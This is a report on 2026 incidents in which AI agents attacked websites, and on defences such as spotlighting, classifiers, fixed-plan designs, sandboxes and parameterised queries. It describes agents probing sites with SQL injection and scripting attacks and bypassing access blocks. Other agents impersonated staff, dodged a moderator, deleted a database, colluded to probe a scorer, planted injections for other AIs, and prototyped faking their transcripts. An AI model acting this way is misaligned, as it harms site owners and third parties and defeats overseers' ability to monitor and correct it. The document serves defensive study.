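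Spread evenly over a day, 200,000 requests come to about 2.3 per second. A similar rate stalled the hypothetical site with 50 database connections because each query there took 30 seconds. Looking up one state's school figures probably takes a few milliseconds, so a site can receive this many requests without any visitor noticing.

Library and Archives Canada received far fewer requests. The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026) reports that agents sent 899 on 28 May and 9 June, apparently in search of divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and that 13 of the requests contained attacks. According to Khaama Press' *AI Agents Attempted to Hack US and Canadian Government Websites, Researchers Say*, the attacks included SQL injection, attempts to switch on a debugging mode, and cross-site scripting, which tries to make a site run an attacker's code in other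 visitors' browsers. TechRadar says the attempts returned empty pages.

Canada said there was no indication that anyone had compromised its systems, according to Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026). Nichols (2026), in *“No indication” AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt*, attributes that statement to Canada's security agency. The statement does not rule out a compromise, but Transluce also found no sign of success.

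Transluce's earlier report, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026), describes three more attempts. Urlquery.net is a security service that opens web addresses for its users and publishes many of the results, so it had kept a record of the agents' requests.

| Dates in 2026 | Site | What the agents tried | Link to OpenAI, according to Transluce |
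|---|---|---|---|
| 25–26 May | University of New Mexico's digital library | SQL injection and requests for files outside the public folders | No direct link |
| 28 May | Data USA, a public statistics site | A few exploit attempts | Linked to agents that OpenAI has confirmed were its own |
| 28 May and 9 June | Library and Archives Canada | 13 attack-like requests | Similar to OpenAI cases, but not confidently attributed |
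| 17 June | US Department of Education | One SQL injection attempt | Not confidently attributed |
| 20–21 June | Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | A few exploit attempts | Linked to agents that OpenAI has confirmed were its own |

In the three earlier cases, the team found no evidence that an exploit had worked, but it couldn't rule out a success because urlquery.net also runs private scans and the agents may have used other services. OpenAI said it was looking into the later reports and had contacted Canadian officials. It has separately acknowledged that its agents interacted with several US government sites, including those of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, in unexpected ways. It said it found no evidence that the agents had reached non-public information.

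In all five incidents, the agents seem to have probed the sites on their own initiative. This is an inference, because Transluce saw the agents' requests but not the pages they had read beforehand, and one of those pages could have suggested the injection. That seems unlikely, since the agents turned to attacks after ordinary requests had failed, and did so on several unrelated sites while looking for different things. Planted text would explain this only if someone had put similar instructions in front of agents searching for Canadian divorces and agents searching for American school counsellors.

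### Non-public files, heavy traffic and visa forms

In one of these research tasks, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines got past repeated access blocks and into non-public areas of Australia's Medicare statistics service, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. Australian officials said the agent read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, but they knew of no access to personal Medicare information. Cable and colleagues think this incident probably overlaps with the attempt they found against the Institute of Health and Welfare.

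TechRadar reports that the Australian government said the system was not compromised, which is hard to reconcile with an outsider writing files to an internal server. The public doesn't know what the agent wrote there. It could have been a harmless temporary file or a program that someone could run later.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, looked for similar activity on its own sites and reported unauthorised edits, failed attempts to exploit a public note-taking tool, and heavy traffic from OpenAI agents (quoted in Willison, 2026). The traffic included "hundreds of thousands of data queries" to the Wikidata Query Service, where anyone can run their own queries on Wikimedia's database of facts.

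The quoted passage doesn't mention an outage. Estimating the load from the total number of queries would require knowing the period they covered and how long each one took. For example, 300,000 quick queries spread over a month would average about one every nine seconds.

In another case, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. Two people told *The New York Times* that all 20 were incomplete and that the department didn't process them. The load on the server was trivial, and any harm was limited to lost staff time.

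### The Gemini tests that reached Epoch AI

In October 2026, agents attacked the website of Epoch AI, which studies AI progress and runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. The agents belonged to Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company that wanted to know whether they would do unauthorised things when their task was impossible. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that the company told them to find the official answers to FrontierMath problems that don't exist, and never to stop or give up. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI has not verified this.

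On 20 October, about 40 agents started searching the live site for administrators' login details and FrontierMath's evaluation logs. Epoch AI noticed and set up a hotline for the agents to write to its staff. The agents sent 487 messages in three hours. In some, they claimed to be real Epoch AI employees, and in others, engineers or auditors who wanted the benchmark's data.

During the same three hours, the agents sent 36,411 requests to a decoy endpoint (an address for programs rather than people) that Epoch AI had planted, or about 900 per agent and 3.4 per second in total. The count shows how long these agents will keep trying, but it doesn't measure the strain on the site, since a decoy need not touch the real database. A later investigation also found SQL injection and more than 200 attempts to open the evaluation logs.

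Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events that month and says that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs discovered the first event when it reread its agents' transcripts, records of everything they had read and written, and told Epoch AI the next morning. The two organisations moved the tests to a copy of the site, but on 23 October some agents reached the real one again. Epoch AI had not consented to the first requests, but from 26 October it agreed to further tests with internet access, in which the agents sent more than 65,000 requests to the decoy and tried SQL injection again.

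Trajectory Labs admits it should have asked for permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. It suspended all its tests on 2 November (GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*).

No planted text is known to have caused the attacks, and Trajectory Labs says it never told the agents to break into anything or impersonate anyone. But it gave them a goal they couldn't honestly achieve and forbade them to quit. The agents chose their methods, but they were less free to take the obvious alternative of reporting that the problems didn't exist. The tests show that agents can behave this way under pressure, but not how often they do so when a user asks for something that can be found.

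The agents used the hotline, and they can only have learned about it from the site, because Epoch AI didn't yet know who was running them. But writing to the staff suited their task, so their response doesn't show whether they would have followed an invitation to do something unrelated, such as searching a library's catalogue.

### A message board on a German wiki

Another incident took place on DSE wiki, a 25-year-old German programming site that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki by four researchers in September 2026, traced about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. TechRadar reports more than 15,000 edits to DSE wiki. The first figure may be higher because it also covers posts on other sites.

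The agents' timed task was to answer a series of questions by searching the web. They weren't supposed to write anything online, but on 24 May they began to post on the wiki, at first mainly lists of useful links. From 16 June, they used it to ask each other for answers and share results.

The wiki's moderator started deleting the pages. On 19 June, an agent noticed that the deletions were going in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. The activity dropped sharply on 22 June, a day after visitors from OpenAI-related addresses first appeared. The four researchers conclude that OpenAI had found out and intervened.

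The agents did damage mostly by cluttering the wiki and taking up the moderator's time, but they also tried cross-site scripting and impersonated the wiki's moderators. SiliconANGLE reports that one expert considered the attempts to tamper with the site to be hacking. Within hours of the first news report, a German researcher began finding other sites where agents had gathered (Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026)).

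According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, the attacks on the wiki, a gym-booking website and the Australian health site caused no significant damage. For the wiki, this was partly because few people still used it. The same 18,000 edits in a month would have done more damage to a busy hospital's internal manual.

### The deleted database at PocketOS

In the clearest case of data loss, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company. The outage lasted more than 30 hours. The agent acted on its own initiative, without any known planted instruction.

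The agent was working for PocketOS, which owned the database, so this incident, like the database demonstrations, is weak evidence of what an agent could do to a third-party site. It is better evidence of what happens after a deletion, because a single mistaken action caused all the harm, without a flood of requests. PocketOS's customers, who had nothing to do with the agent, presumably lost the service too. Railway, which hosted the database, later introduced a delay before deletions take effect.

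### Agents told to attack a simulated target

In several other incidents, the operator had told the agent to attack a simulated target, but the agent targeted a real site. Irregular, which tests models' hacking skills for AI developers, had built a simulated network and invented a company as the target, but the company's name happened to match a real domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that most runs stayed in the simulation, but in a handful, models tried to get into the real company's site. The environment had internet access, and nobody had told the models to go to that site.

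Anthropic found similar cases when it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs. It had incorrectly told Claude that the environment was a simulation without internet access. In six runs, Claude attacked real organisations using basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. Google's Gemini got into systems at three companies in May and stopped each time after determining that the company was real.

Here the agent's own operator told it to attack, but the attack was aimed at the wrong target. The agent was neither following planted text nor acting on its own initiative. These cases are still relevant because the site's log would look much the same.

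They also show that any list of incidents must be incomplete. Google knew about its three cases in July but didn't disclose them until *The Wall Street Journal* asked, because it considered them harmless. OpenAI and its outside reviewers published reports in August on the Hugging Face attack, but the reports didn't explicitly mention the German wiki.

### Agents that followed other agents' messages

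The July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, comes closest to a live attack on a third party that spread through text. OpenAI had given the AI agents involved a benchmark of hacking tasks called ExploitGym and meant to keep the agents apart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 went on to take part in the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

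A typical agent came across the message board, read the other posts and joined in. The agents mainly tried to work out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. METR says the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

During the attack, the agents also used a service belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, as a base. The customer had left it open so that anyone on the internet could run code on it, and the agents did. They got into Hugging Face's systems, and its security team had to mount an emergency response, but 80,000 Hours reports no major damage to Hugging Face or its customers.

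Whether this counts as prompt injection depends on how much the messages changed the agents' goals. A typical injection diverts an agent from what its user wants. Here, the writers and readers of the messages had the same task, which the operator had chosen to test hacking. The messages gave an agent a target and a method that it might never have found by itself, but they didn't have to make it pursue a stranger's goals.

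Agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions that changed what the recipients did. Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, sees the ingredients of a worm in this behavior, an attack that spreads by itself from one system to the next. He argues that email or shared documents could carry such instructions between agents that belong to different people. This is a prediction about agents outside the laboratory, where the recipient would usually have a different task from the sender.

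In another July incident, an agent wrote prompt injections aimed at other people's AI agents during a hacking challenge run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI ran the challenge 122 times, using several models with open internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. It also planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them and run the code.

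AISI found no real-world harm from the incident, so there is no sign that another organisation's agent obeyed. Later agents in the same tests, however, found and reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left for them. The incident also weakens an assumption in surveys of planted text, which try to work out what the person who wrote the text wanted. Some of it may now come from an agent whose operator never intended to attack anyone.

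### The AGENTS.md file

The closest known case of instructions planted by a person is a malicious AGENTS.md file that became public in October 2026. AGENTS.md is a rules file like those in the Cursor tests, and many coding agents read it automatically when they open a project. This one contained instructions to run code targeting the user's machine.

This case has two of the elements missing from the incidents above, because a person wrote the text and meant it to make someone else's agent run code. But the target was the user's own computer. Agents are also supposed to follow rules files, so a model that resists instructions in strangers' web comments could still obey this text.

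Code running on a user's laptop can send requests anywhere the laptop can, so with little extra technical work the same kind of file could be used to send a thousand searches to a third-party site, such as a library's. No known incident has involved such searches.

### Telling instruction from initiative

A site's log can contain hints about whether a planted command caused a request. At the Department of Education, the odd state IDs just before the injection suggest that the agent was trying one thing after another. A planted command would more likely produce the attack-like request at once, and perhaps the identical request from many agents with unrelated tasks. Neither pattern is proof, because planted text can also give an agent only a goal and leave it to work out the steps.

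The operator's transcript is much better evidence if it records the time of each step and all the text the model received, including hidden parts of pages, text in images, messages from other agents, and notes saved in earlier sessions. An investigator can read backwards from the first attack-like request, looking for the target's address or any suggestion to attack it. If the transcript is complete and contains neither, planted text can't have caused the request.

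An agent that read a planted instruction might have acted the same way without it. To check, the operator can rerun the task many times with and without the passage, using saved copies of the pages and a copy of the target site. If an agent searches the library's catalogue in 18 of 20 runs with the blog comment and in 1 of 20 without it, the comment was almost certainly the cause. If the counts are 12 and 11, the agent would probably have searched anyway. Nakibly and Babo used a simple version of this comparison when they reran their GitHub attacks without the hidden text.

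Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and the text may include an explicit motive. The four researchers who studied the German wiki saw only the agents' posts, and they think OpenAI's internal reasoning records would reveal much more. METR's reviewers, who spent six days at OpenAI, could use such records to reconstruct why agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

An agent's written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading. AISI had full transcripts of its own tests and still found mixed evidence on whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. METR found that the agents had researched how to alter or delete their own transcripts and built working prototypes for faking records of tool calls. The operator therefore needs a second record that the agent can't change, such as one kept by the network equipment that passes on its requests.

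The public knows about so many incidents in training and test runs largely because AI companies keep transcripts of them. Nobody has published a review like Anthropic's for agents in everyday use, even though these agents are the most likely to read a stranger's comment while working for someone else. Incidents involving them could go unrecognized. For example, if a comment under a book review led an agent to run searches that slowed down a library's catalogue, the library would see some unexplained searches, and the user would receive a summary of the review.

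## Defences in the agent and how they have tested

Warnings, training and filters make a model less likely to obey planted text, but attackers who adapt to these defences usually succeed. A firmer approach is to choose all the agent's actions before it reads a web page. Planted text then can't add an action, though it can still change a value in a permitted query. Most websites lack the interface this approach needs. These defences mainly protect the agent's user. Limits on the requests an agent can send do more to protect third-party sites.

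### Marking page content as untrusted

An operator can change a page's text before the model receives it. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) describes Spotlighting, a Microsoft method that marks or encodes outside text so that the model treats it as data. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the page, in case the model is no longer following it. Keeping the page's structure may also help, since models in Khodayari and colleagues' trials obeyed planted text most often when they received plain text.

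Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, add little to the agent's input and work well against a fixed set of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of both on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks for agents that use tools such as email and calendars. The benchmark's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. When the team used a program to search for attacks that worked against each defence, the success rate rose above 95% for both.

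### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions usually come first, then the user's, while web pages and other tool results have no authority. Chen and colleagues mention two training methods. StruQ uses examples that keep the request separate from the data, and SecAlign rewards the model for answers that planted text hasn't affected. Attacks on a related model, Meta SecAlign, succeeded only 2% of the time in AgentDojo's standard test, but Nasr and colleagues raised the success rate to 96%.

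A trained model still has to infer the source of an instruction from the text it receives, so attackers can make planted text look as if it came from a higher-ranked source. Many of the successful attacks on trained models used this method.

Training adds no extra step when the agent runs, but it can't simply teach the model to ignore pages. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that what an agent reads in one round has to influence what it does in the next. If a library's search page says to enter the surname first, a useful agent will do so. The model has to tell that instruction apart from a planted one, even though both are sentences on a web page.

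### Filters that look for planted text

A filter is usually a separate, smaller model that checks each page before the agent reads it. Developers train it on harmless text and known attacks.

Filters sometimes block harmless pages, and stricter filters block more of them. Many of the attacks that got past filters in Nasr and colleagues' tests weren't obviously harmful. A filter that caught them would probably also block many ordinary web pages, which are full of instructions such as recipes and installation guides.

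MELON, another defence, checks the agent's behaviour instead of the page's wording. It runs the model a second time, replacing the user's task with a harmless request for a summary. If the model makes the same tool call again, the page probably caused it. This catches some malicious text that looks innocent, but it roughly doubles the computation.

### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop users from getting harmful answers rather than to stop planted text. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. The team used programs that generate an attack, measure how close it came to working, revise it and try again. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants.

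| Defence | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks some of the text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

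The attackers reached these rates after many rounds of improving their attacks, so the rates don't mean that 95% of planted comments would work. Unlike someone commenting on a blog, the attackers also had plenty of computing power and, in the filter tests, could see the filter's confidence scores.

The people in the competition had only limited information about their targets, but between them they succeeded in every scenario. The automatic search succeeded only 69% of the time on a selected set of scenarios. But the human result shows only that at least one of several hundred people could beat each defence.

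A filter that experts can beat may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues think filters can stop unsophisticated attacks, and most of the planted text that surveys have found on the live web consists of a few copied phrases. Relying on a low attack success rate from a fixed test is dangerous when the attacker has studied the agent.

### Asking the user first

Many harnesses ask the user to approve risky actions. The user knows the task and should notice if the agent tries to do something else, but may stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

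Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not have run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

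The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have paid less attention. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace approval requests with an automatic check. But real users would have to be several times more careful than the testers for approval to be a strong defence.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that one plan gets more attention than fifty separate commands. However, many of those users may simply dislike the proposed approach.

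Approval probably protects a third-party site even less than it protects the user. A search in a library's catalogue looks harmless, and a user who clicks "don't ask again" after the first search may have approved many later ones. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have clicked that option for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission requests.

### An automatic check, and a comparison of Claude Code and Codex

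In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier, rather than the user, reviews each tool call. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Another check scans tool results for planted instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning before the model reads the results. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers.

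Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the check may allow some risky actions, block some harmless ones, and add to the cost and delay of tool calls. In tests, the classifier at first missed 12% of synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, the company whose Gemini agents later attacked Epoch AI's website, to compare Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex. The test used versions available on 17 July 2026. It had 72 scenarios with planted text, which Trajectory Labs kept from Anthropic, and each ran 10 times.

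| Agent and model | No approval or check | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude Code result is weak evidence about auto mode because the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it represents about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, so the check had almost nothing left to stop. The Codex figures are better evidence that automatic checks help, since successful attacks fell from about 137 to 42.

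Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the attempts repeat the same 72 scenarios. If the repeats added no information, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were new to every model in the comparison. But nobody adapted them to the agents under test, which is the weakness Nasr and colleagues criticise. The test used Trajectory Labs' own browser connection and left out the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic check by the time Anthropic published the results. The attacks were meant to harm the user, for example by stealing data, so the comparison doesn't show how often either agent would flood someone else's site.

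Repeated attacks succeeded far more often in the tests reported in Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5. The newer models may be much safer, but the two sets of tests are too different to show by how much.

Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but wanted more independent confirmation of the results on planted text. Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time (reported in Willison, 2026). Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, gives the results as three or four successes in five runs, depending on the version. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a tailored attack can succeed where 72 general ones failed.

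An agent's job can also make planted text harder to reject. Vaughan (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench*, reports on a July 2026 study of Codex Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code in which 66.5% of malicious requests in project issue trackers got past every safeguard. A coding agent that handles issue-tracker requests is supposed to do what strangers ask, so it can't refuse an instruction merely because a stranger wrote it.

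### Fixing the plan before the agent reads a page

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an agent between two models. The planning model calls the tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes instead to a reading model that has no tools.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, writes the plan as a program. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues explain in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) that the planning model receives only the user's request and writes the complete plan before the agent reads anything else. Ordinary software called an interpreter then carries out the plan. When the plan needs a fact from a page, the interpreter gets it from the reading model and stores it without passing it to the planning model. The interpreter also enforces rules about data, such as not sending private notes to an address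 from a web page.

CaMeL's tests used tools with clear meanings, such as one that sends an email. Many web agents can only click and type, and a click on the same spot can open a product page or delete an item, depending on the page. In May 2026, Piet and colleagues proposed a design for the web called compile-and-execute. Each website gets a set of named operations, such as searching for an author, with exact descriptions of their inputs, outputs and effects. A model called the compiler reads the user's request and these descriptions, then writes a program. The compiler can test the program on made-up data but can't see the real pages, and no model can change the program once it starts.

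### One task and two planted comments

Suppose a blog reviews a novel by Austen. A user asks an agent to find out who wrote the novel and which of the author's books the town library has. The compiled program might look like this:

```
page   = blog.get_page(address)
author = reading_model(page, "Who wrote the novel under review?")
books  = library.search_by_author(author)
show(books)
```

One comment under the review instructs any AI reading the page to run a hundred searches on a museum's website. Even if the reading model treats this as a genuine instruction, it has no tools to run the searches, and no line of the program contacts the museum. At worst, the model returns something other than a name, and either the interpreter rejects the answer or the library receives one pointless search.

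Another comment claims that Dickens wrote the novel. If the reading model gives Dickens as the author, the program searches the library for Dickens, and the user gets the wrong list. The comment doesn't need to contain an instruction, and every step is permitted, but the value is wrong. *SPA* (2026) gives the more serious example of a payment that goes to an attacker's bank account because the agent took the account number from outside text.

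Searching for Dickens instead of Austen makes no difference to the library, but other values could do more harm. A very broad search term may take the database longer to process, and if the library's application has a SQL injection flaw, the value might become part of a command. The interpreter can check the form of a value, for example by rejecting any name longer than 60 characters. But it can't reject every apostrophe without also rejecting O'Brien, and no check of this kind would reveal that Dickens is the wrong author.

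A value can also change how many queries the agent sends. If the user asks for every book that commenters recommend, the program needs a loop that runs one search per title. A comment listing 5,000 titles could then cause 5,000 searches without changing the program. Piet and colleagues' guarantee that planted text can't add an action doesn't limit how often the program repeats an action it already contains. The compiler would have to add a limit, such as 20 searches per task.

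Planted text can also influence a program's decisions. Piet and colleagues discuss, for example, the task of deleting a shop's negative reviews. A reading model classifies each review, so text that misleads the model could cause the program to delete a positive one.

A fixed program also helps when an agent probes a site on its own initiative. Defences against planted text, such as marks, filters and training, aren't designed to stop this. The agents that attacked public data services in 2026 seem to have done so after ordinary requests had failed. With a fixed program, no model chooses the next request, so after a failed search the agent can only follow the steps already in the program.

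### How much of the web could work this way

Piet and colleagues examined all 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark with simulated shops, forums and other sites. They judged that a program written in advance could do all of them. For 699 tasks (81%), the program wouldn't need a model while it ran. The other 161 (19%) would need a model to read text, for example to decide whether a review is negative.

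These figures come from six people who labelled the tasks by hand, and no agent carried out the tasks. The labels also assume that every site has a complete and trustworthy set of operations. The real interface of WebArena's forum supports only 33% of the forum's 129 tasks. A developer can build the missing operations by automating a browser, but has to repair them when the site changes.

If a model helps build these operations from live pages, it may read planted text and produce a poisoned operation, which could affect every later task. Piet and colleagues therefore want people or other software to check generated operations before the compiler can use them. *SPA* warns that tool descriptions can themselves mislead a planning model. This matters because Piet and colleagues assume that website owners are honest, while Khodayari and colleagues found most planted text in sites' own content.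 Such text on an ordinary page would still count as data, but a dishonest owner could also write misleading descriptions for the compiler.

The design is less flexible than an ordinary agent. If a user types "furnture", a compiled program may search for that exact word and stop when it finds nothing, whereas an ordinary agent would see the empty result and correct the spelling. The program can switch to an ordinary agent when it gets stuck, but planted text can then determine the agent's actions again. Piet and colleagues suggest that the program should instead report the error, write a new program without showing the compiler any page content, or ask the user before continuing with fewer permissions. The design doesn't work at all for some tasks, such as reading a user's email and carrying out every request in it.

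In return, the agent needs less computing while it runs, because a model doesn't have to choose each action. The operator can also reuse a program for common tasks and inspect it before it contacts any site.

### Fixed plans for agents that use a screen

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL, a defence of this kind, to agents that look at a screen and click, and tested them on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. The planning model couldn't see the screen, so its plan had to cover every likely situation, including cookie notices and failed clicks. The average plan had 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls in AgentDojo.

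The team's main result is that the defence keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the defence, the protected agent completed 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first attempt. To reach the higher rate, a user would need to run several plans and have some way of recognising a good one. The protected agent also used about 1.9 times as many tokens.

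A fixed plan didn't stop what the researchers call branch steering, in which a page misleads the model reading it into choosing a harmful branch of the plan. For example, an advertisement can look like the cookie notice that the plan expects, so the agent clicks it and goes to the attacker's site. Versions of this attack got past every check the researchers tried. An attacker could also use it to send unwanted visits to a third-party site, though the agent would still follow its plan when it arrived. Named operations avoid this problem because no model has to find the right spot to click.

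### Leaks and looser designs

A planted instruction can leak data through a step already in the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) examines this mathematically and confirms that planted text can't add a tool call in the two-model design, but it gives an example in which the reading model copies private notes into a reply that the plan then sends. Labels that record where data came from can block this, but labelling only the data isn't always enough, because which branch the plan takes can also reveal information.

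*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects more broadly that neither CaMeL nor Fides, a similar system, offers a sound guarantee for agents that generate arbitrary code as they work. Piet and colleagues avoid the problem by not letting a program run code generated during the task. This simplifies the guarantee but rules out some jobs people give to coding agents.

Software work is a difficult case because an agent has to run a test, read the error and decide what to do next. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise that divides the work between an Explore Agent, which reads everything but can't act, and a Safe Agent, which acts but can't read untrusted text. The Explore Agent passes on only short hints, and a filter checks each one. The paper reports that this prevented attacks while keeping the agents useful on both software tasks and AgentDojo.

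This defence relies on the observation that attacks on the strongest current models tend to need long texts. A hint may be too short to persuade a model to delete files, one of the attackers' goals in the software test, but it can easily contain a suggestion to search a particular website. The Safe Agent is supposed to follow useful suggestions, so the design may be weaker against planted requests that look like a natural part of the task.

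All these designs limit an agent's freedom to make it more secure, as *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* recommends. They are easiest to use when the operator knows in advance what the agent is for.

### Sandboxes and limits on outgoing requests

A sandbox isolates a program from the rest of the machine. If planted text makes an agent delete every file it can reach, the user loses only what is in the sandbox. But a sandbox with an open internet connection does not protect third-party sites, such as the real company's website that Irregular's models tried to get into.

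To protect other people's sites, the operator has to limit the requests that leave the agent's sandbox. The operator can permit only certain addresses, allow only requests that read data, or limit how often the agent contacts each site. Each measure stops something different. For example, an agent that can only read data can't post reviews or create accounts, but it can still send searches that take the site a long time to run.

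Operators often restrict agents to a list of approved domains, which may give them too much confidence in what the agent reads there. The list controls which addresses an agent can visit, but not who wrote the text on the page. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker can use any wiki page, comment field or third-party widget on an approved domain. If the blog and the library are both on the list, a comment on the blog can still send the agent to the library, though not to the museum, which isn't on the list.

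A list also has to cover every way the agent's software can contact the internet. In an attack called EchoLeak, a single email caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak company data through images and links that the software fetched automatically. It is therefore safer to enforce the list on the network connection than only in the agent's browser tool. Foerster and colleagues mention ceLLMate, which applies rules to a browser agent's web requests, but they say it is hard to adapt to agents that control a whole desktop.

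A research agent may need to visit sites that nobody can predict, so limiting its requests is often more practical than listing allowed sites. In the earlier example, 100 slow searches from each agent that obeyed the injection stalled a site with 50 database connections. If each agent were limited to 5 searches per site for each task, the same agents would need only about 4 connections. The operator could also limit the total number of searches from all its agents, which would help even if far more of them obeyed.

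Such limits can slow legitimate research, and they benefit the user little because they protect someone else's site. A sandbox protects the operator's own customers, so the operator has a stronger reason to pay for one.

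## Defences at the site and its database

The owner of a third-party site, like the town library in the earlier example, can control how its own database handles requests, but can't fix other people's agents or remove planted text from other people's pages. That control is enough to prevent most lasting damage, because database permissions and parameterised queries work the same way whoever sends the request. Overload is harder to prevent, because each search may be one that the library offers to everyone.

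### Parameterised queries

An unsafe catalogue search might contain these two lines:

```
query = "SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = '" + name + "'"
database.run(query)
```

This is the version that a search for O'Brien breaks. The safe version uses a placeholder:

```
query = "SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?"
database.run(query, [name])
```

This finds O'Brien's books. It also prevents SQL injection through the author field, whether the input comes from a person, an agent following instructions in a comment, or an agent probing on its own initiative.

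A placeholder can stand only for a value, and GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) warns that developers can't parameterise some parts of a query. If the catalogue lets visitors sort books by title or year, for example, the name of the sort column is part of the command. The application should check the visitor's choice against a fixed list and supply the column name itself. Stored procedures, which are named commands kept in the database, can protect as well as placeholders, but OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* notes that they aren't always safe.

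Input can also be valid but false. Amit (2026), in *From Recon to Free Flights*, describes an attack in which a customer convinces a fictional AI travel agent that they have already paid for a flight. The customer gets a free ticket only if the booking system accepts the agent's claim without checking it. Amit, who works for the security company Akamai, recommends that every back-end system check such claims itself, for instance by looking up the payment in its own records.

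### Narrow permissions

Cloudflare's *How to prevent SQL injection* recommends least privilege alongside parameterised queries. The library's search page only has to read the table of books, so its database login needs a single permission:

`GRANT SELECT ON books TO catalogue_search;`

Staff can add books through a separate page with a separate login. If the search page has a SQL injection flaw, an attacker still can't use it to change the catalogue or read borrowers' addresses, as long as the search page's login owns no tables and only has permission to read the catalogue.

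In Pedro and colleagues' bookshop, where a language model wrote the database queries, a read-only login also protected stored data from changes. But many small sites run on packaged software that uses one login for everything, including its own updates, and their owners can't easily split it into separate logins.

### Limits on time, rows and cost

A read-only login can still run slow queries, so a site that lets the public write queries also needs to limit how much work each query can do. The most direct way is a time limit. In the earlier example of a site with 50 database connections, a 2-second limit was enough to keep the site running. In PostgreSQL, an ordinary login can change its own time limit, so a site that accepts whole queries should have a separate program that cancels slow ones.

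A row limit keeps answers short but doesn't always reduce the database's work. A query for the library's ten most borrowed books returns only ten rows, though the database may have to count every loan to find them. A limit on estimated work rejects a query before it runs if the database predicts that it will take too much work, but these estimates can be badly wrong. Some cloud databases can instead cap the amount of data a query reads, which also protects the owner from a large bill.

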